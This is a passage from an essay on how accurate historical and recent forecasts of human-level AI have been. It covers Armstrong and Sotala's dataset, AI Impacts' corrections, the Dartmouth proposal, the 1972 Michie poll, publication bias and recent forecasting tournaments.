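Armstrong and Sotala also compared the 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed with the whole set. Most of the 15 came from before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s. The time between a forecast and its predicted date was distributed similarly in both groups, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same biases as the old ones.

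AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this does not follow. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every forecast due by then had failed, and every other forecast was still open. The failed forecasts were therefore simply the ones already due, and forecasts with short timelines come due sooner than those with long ones.

The following example shows the effect. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. Their forecasts then fall due in these years:

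| Made in | Ten-year forecast | Twenty-year forecast | Thirty-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 |
| 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
| 2000 | 2010 | 2020 | 2030 |

If AI has not arrived by the end of 2010, six forecasts have failed: three ten-year forecasts, two twenty-year forecasts and one thirty-year forecast. Ten-year forecasts make up half of the failures but only a third of all the forecasts. The failures therefore look more optimistic than the full set, even though forecasters behaved the same way throughout.

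For the full set to match the failures, with ten-, twenty- and thirty-year forecasts in the ratio 3:2:1, later forecasters would have to behave differently from earlier ones. In the example, a new batch made in 2010 could produce this match with six ten-year forecasts, three twenty-year forecasts and no thirty-year forecasts, bringing the totals to nine, six and three. So the resemblance that Armstrong and Sotala noticed suggests, if anything, that forecasting habits had changed.

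This distortion would hardly matter if the forecasts were short compared with the period over which people made them, but AI Impacts puts both at around twenty years in the MIRI dataset. AI Impacts also compared old forecasts with new ones directly, whether or not their predicted dates had passed, which is a better test.

The same effect partly explains Simon's prominence as an example of failed prediction. A forecast made in 1960 that human-level AI was a century away cannot yet be counted as a failure, because 2060 has not arrived.

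### What survives

Neither correction affects the argument from psychology, the finding that forecasters do not tend to predict AI will arrive around the time of their own deaths, or the spread of the predicted dates, which is the study's strongest result.

Forecasts that disagree this much cannot be accurate on the whole, whatever the true date is. Their average squared error equals the square of their standard deviation plus the square of the gap between their average and the true date. In a 2014 follow-up, Armstrong and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 26 years, excluding forecasts beyond 2100. The root-mean-square error is therefore 26 years if the average forecast is exactly right, and larger if it is wrong. Some of the scatter arises because people made the forecasts at different times, but most of the forecasts date from within about twenty years of one another.

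It is harder to tell whether these forecasters were overconfident, because most of them, like Simon, gave no probabilities. When they gave a range, Armstrong reduced it to its midpoint, discarding the width needed to judge overconfidence.

The tendency to predict AI about twenty years ahead holds up in a weaker form, mainly among AGI researchers and futurists. AI Impacts notes that some reasonable forecasts of AI's arrival stay the same distance ahead as time passes without it. If a forecaster thinks AI has a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, the chance that it arrives within the next twenty years is about 50 per cent, and it is still about 50 per cent if AI has not arrived ten or thirty years later. Such a forecaster could honestly say "about twenty years" in 1960, 1980 and 2000. A constant yearly chance may not be a sensible belief about AI, but repeating the same interval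 does not by itself show that a forecaster has ignored the evidence.

### The case studies of 2014

The 2014 follow-up repeated the faulty comparison between experts and non-experts because Grace had not yet found the mistake. Most of the paper is five case studies, including the one on Dreyfus.

The study of Kurzweil's predictions shows why forecasters should not mark their own work. In 1999 Kurzweil published a long list of predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, allowing two extra years for each to come true. The volunteers rated them "true" or "weakly true" 42 per cent of the time, which Armstrong and colleagues thought impressive for such specific predictions. Kurzweil gave himself 102 out of 108 in one review and 127 out of 147 in another. Simon also gave himself a high score, claiming to have got three out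 of four right.

The case closest to Simon's is the proposal for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence". John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote it in 1955. They proposed that ten people spend two months trying to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that were then reserved for humans, and improve themselves.

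Armstrong and colleagues tried to judge the Dartmouth proposal by what people knew in 1955, and were impressed. The group behind it had as good a claim to expertise as anyone alive: Rochester had designed IBM's first mass-produced general-purpose computer, and Shannon had founded information theory. They broke the problem into parts, knew that exhaustive search was inefficient, and suggested simple models to start from. They had also solved hard problems this way before. Computers were already doing calculations that had once needed highly skilled people, and nobody yet had good reason to think that understanding an English sentence would be harder.

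There were reasons for doubt even then, since early successes might have come from the easiest problems and philosophers had long insisted that the mind was complicated. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, so hoping to build AI on it meant assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary. Armstrong and colleagues thought the proposal needed only more humility about which parts might turn out to be hard, as all of them did. "Rarely have such plausible predictions turned out to be so wrong," they wrote, and in 2014 they considered every one of the tasks unfinished.

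That verdict is a little harsh, because the organisers said they thought a "significant advance" was possible on "one or more" of the problems in a summer, which is much less than solving them. But the case does show that capable people with sound methods can badly misjudge the difficulty of AI, so a wrong forecast is poor evidence that the forecaster was careless.

Much of what Armstrong and colleagues said in defence of the Dartmouth organisers also applies to Simon, who made his forecasts two years later and could cite working programs. Their one criticism applies more strongly to him, because he named four specific results and predicted all of them within ten years, while the Dartmouth group left open which problems would be solved and to what extent.

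## Open Philanthropy and AI Impacts on early optimism

Simon's missed forecasts count more against experts in general if other experts of his time shared his expectations. In the 2010s, Muehlhauser's study for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and AI Impacts' comparison of the MIRI dataset with surveys both found that some early researchers were very optimistic, but that this optimism was less widespread than commonly thought.

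### Forecasts in their original settings

Muehlhauser (2016) read or skimmed several histories of AI for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, then checked the original texts of many forecasts for context. He also tried to work out what he would have believed at the time.

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy placed the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, and other researchers shared Simon's optimism in those years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a "really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which put its arrival between about 1972 and 1989. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent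 machine in a decade.

Good's dates failed too, but he handled uncertainty better than Simon did. He gave a range, and he said only that it was "odds on" that anyone would build such a machine within a century. He also changed his mind. In 1962 he expected machines to take over the hardest problems of science by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years. Simon still said in 1998 that he would make the same forecasts again.

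The most extreme forecast of the period may not be genuine. In a 1970 *Life* article about Shakey, a robot built at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that many quotations in the article were imaginary or out of context, and that Darrach had described demonstrations nobody gave him. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

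Muehlhauser gives good reasons to stop using the quotation, but they do not show that Minsky was a sceptic. In the 1990s, Minsky recalled that he had agreed with McCarthy, who used to say that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. However, the earliest record of either man expressing such uncertainty dates from 1977, after the early optimism had faded, and what Minsky published under his own name in 1967 was optimistic.

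The quotation is one of Muehlhauser's two examples of exaggerated hype. The other is Simon's sentence about "any work that a man can do", which looks less like a forecast of human-level AI in context.

### Shannon and Pierce

Some eminent people disagreed with Simon at the time. Claude Shannon had helped write the Dartmouth proposal in 1955, but at a 1961 panel discussion he said that attempts to simulate thought had met with "but qualified success". He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would need a new type of computer, in which groups of components performed a function together and no single part had an identifiable function. In 1963 he predicted "remarkable advances" within ten or twenty years from heuristic programming, Simon's own method, but he thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all.

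John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs, spoke on the same panel and began by admitting he was no expert on computers. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it ignored how computers would change. Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long they would have to wait, and whether he would live to see it. Minsky's bet, like Simon's "visible future", had no date. Pierce gave no date either, and said he did not know what would happen.

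Muehlhauser guesses that he might well have been swept up in the optimism if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. He thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce if he had spent more than 40 hours and his job had been to estimate the pace of progress for a funder, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus.

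Nobody can test a guess like that, and Muehlhauser admits he cannot forget how the next fifty years went. He also notes that people in the 1950s and 1960s took long-range forecasting more seriously than they do now, and that the best-known studies of how badly experts forecast had not yet appeared. The careful analyst would have had to side with Shannon against Simon, Minsky and probably McCarthy, since Shannon was the only clear sceptic Muehlhauser could find among the early AI scientists. But Shannon's reputation was probably higher than theirs, so siding with him would not have meant ignoring expert opinion.

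There may have been more sceptics than the record shows. Most early AI papers contain nothing about how fast the field would move, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

### From 95 forecasts to 65

AI Impacts revised the MIRI dataset that Armstrong and Sotala had used, cutting it from 95 forecasts to 65. It removed duplicates, survey results entered as one person's forecast, repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, and entries not about general AI. It also added a few forecasts that the original search had missed.

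AI Impacts then changed the method for converting a statement into a year. Its main measure is the earliest year by which a statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not. On this measure, Simon's 1965 forecast of "within twenty years" becomes 1985. Armstrong's midpoint rule gives 1975 if the phrase means a range. The choice of rule therefore moves the forecast by ten years, half its length, and 1985 is surely closer to what Simon meant.

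The newer measure can mislead in the other direction. If someone says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000, the forecast is recorded as 3000, although the speaker may expect AI much sooner. The median date across the revised dataset is 2037 on AI Impacts' measure and 2030 on Armstrong and Sotala's.

The median forecast in the dataset put human-level AI 30 years ahead, and all six forecasts from before 1980 were shorter than that. If the early forecasts had been typical, each would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been 0.5⁶, or 1 in 64, which AI Impacts reports as 1.6 per cent.

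The 1.6 per cent figure probably overstates the evidence. AI Impacts had planned to divide the forecasts at the year 2000, and with that split the early and late groups looked much alike. The 1980 dividing line seems to have been chosen after looking at the data, and anyone who searches for an odd cluster has a more than 1.6 per cent chance of finding one. The calculation also treats the six forecasts as independent, although the early AI scientists worked in a small field and knew one another's opinions. If the six forecasts represent only three independent opinions, the chance rises to 1 in 8.

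The 65 forecasts used to define "typical" are an odd collection too. By Muehlhauser's count, 18 came from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. A search among machine-learning researchers might have produced a different median. Even so, the early forecasts were probably somewhat optimistic, since six out of six is a lopsided result and Simon's forecast of twenty years is well below the median.

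### The survey of 1972

The best evidence that early experts in general were not so optimistic comes from a poll taken in 1972. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the answers of British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI. They estimated how long it would take to build a computer system with intelligence "at adult human level":

| Time to human-level AI | Share of respondents |
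|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

Simon's twenty years would have put him in the most optimistic group, with about a quarter of the respondents.

Michie and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* both report that 67 people took part in the poll, but Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, gives 63. Perhaps four people skipped this question. Michie refers to "those replying" to another question in the same poll, which suggests that not everyone answered every question. Either number is about ten times the six early forecasts in the revised dataset.

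Grace takes the median answer to be fifty years, which is longer than the thirty to forty years usual in later surveys. But the respondents apparently had only five options, with none between 20 and 50 years, so people who expected AI in 35 years may have chosen 50. If the expectations of those who chose 50 were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be 20 + 30 × (50 − 27)/32, or about 42 years, which is still no more optimistic than the estimates of later experts.

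The poll does not show what the same people thought in 1960. By 1972 Simon's deadline for a chess champion had passed, machine translation had lost its funding and Dreyfus had published his attack, so some respondents may once have agreed with Simon and later changed their minds. Grace allows that researchers may have been extremely optimistic in the very early days, but concludes that they soon arrived at something like modern views rather than continuing to predict that AI was twenty years away.

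Grace pointed out in 2015 that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet proved wrong. The fifty-year deadline passed in 2022, so now only the answers of "more than 50 years", given by 42 per cent of respondents, have not been proved wrong.

### Which forecasts reach print

The early public forecasts were all under 30 years, while the median in the 1972 poll was around 42 to 50 years. Part of the gap may come from publication bias, if people are more likely to state and repeat forecasts with early dates.

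AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes several ways published forecasts could skew toward earlier dates. People like to state beliefs they think others do not share. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and a publisher has more reason to print the book. Optimists are also more likely to join the field.

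Other distortions arise when researchers collect the forecasts. Ray Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Mitchell Kapor bet that none would. The original dataset included Kurzweil's side as a forecast and left out Kapor's. A subtler omission is harder to correct. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and the rest won't, so a reader who collects the forecasts will find only the early ones.

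To estimate the size of the bias, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, who answer because they are asked. In one set of interviews, AI researchers gave a median date 11 years later than comparable public statements, while the median for researchers working directly on human-level AI was two years earlier. Overall, AI Impacts puts the effect at less than a decade. Its *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) suggests a larger effect, of around two decades, when forecasts come from groups that are already optimistic. Surveying those groups would not remove that bias.

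An estimated bias of a decade is not quite enough to close the gap of at least twelve years between the early forecasts and the 1972 poll. But the estimate comes almost entirely from forecasts made since 2000, and the bias may have been larger when only a handful of people were publishing dates. A dataset of predicted years could include Simon's forecast of twenty years, but not Shannon's "a long way in the future" or Pierce's admission that he did not know. Simon looks typical of the early researchers who published dates, though there is little reason to think he was typical of everyone who understood computers.

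### Forecasters who were too slow

People who cite Simon usually want to show that AI forecasts run early. Several recent ones have run late. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, held a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", who have unusually good records at predicting world events. By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

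| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These forecasts allow a fairer test of overconfidence than Simon's, because they came with probabilities. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, just as Simon's four forecasts depended on heuristic search. If the outcomes were as closely correlated as possible, the chance of all four could be as high as the smallest single probability, which is 8.6 per cent for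 the experts and 2.3 per cent for the superforecasters. On that assumption, the experts' miss is unremarkable, but the superforecasters still seem to have been too confident that progress would be slow.

The same people were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Knowing the field didn't help much, since experts and superforecasters did almost equally well on the questions the institute could score.

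Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public were furthest behind, and AI experts were closer but still too slow. Todd had an interest in this result, having argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but he judged his own forecasts too slow as well. The heads of AI companies, by contrast, were too optimistic, as Simon had been. Advances they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. They are also the group most like Simon, who was promoting a field he had helped to build.

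Not every recent forecast underestimated the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast was mostly about right on tests related to AI research. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews the milestone forecasts that 352 experts made in 2016 and finds that their errors were small. Only one of the experts' 90 per cent confidence intervals failed, the one for the video game Angry Birds. The article is less favourable about the 2022 follow-up survey.

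These results weaken the argument that a forecast of AI progress is probably too early because Simon's were. Someone who had applied that reasoning in 2022 and moved every date later would have made the errors larger. The comparison with Simon is reasonably close because his 1957 forecasts were also about single achievements, and one was about mathematics.

The results are much weaker evidence about human-level AI. Progress on tests can outpace forecasts while some harder part of the problem delays everything else, a possibility Dreyfus raised. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the questions it had scored and their views about long-term risks, so short-run accuracy does not yet show whose long-run judgement to trust.

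Experts still disagree about long-run AI timelines, and their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than researchers had said in 2022. When the survey asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, instead of every task, the 50 per cent date was 2116. Simon's phrase "any work that a man can do" could mean every task or every occupation.

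The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of them put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81 per cent, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent. Williams reported that Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. The proof came more than thirteen years before the deadline, though one success does not refute a forecast of 30 per cent.

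The panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050 in its survey of April and May 2026. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the panel defined AGI as a system that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* forecasts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Benaich marks his own predictions each year, and counts one with several conditions as correct only if all of them are met. Lee asks how he will mark this one, which is much the same complaint that Bellman made about Simon in 1958.
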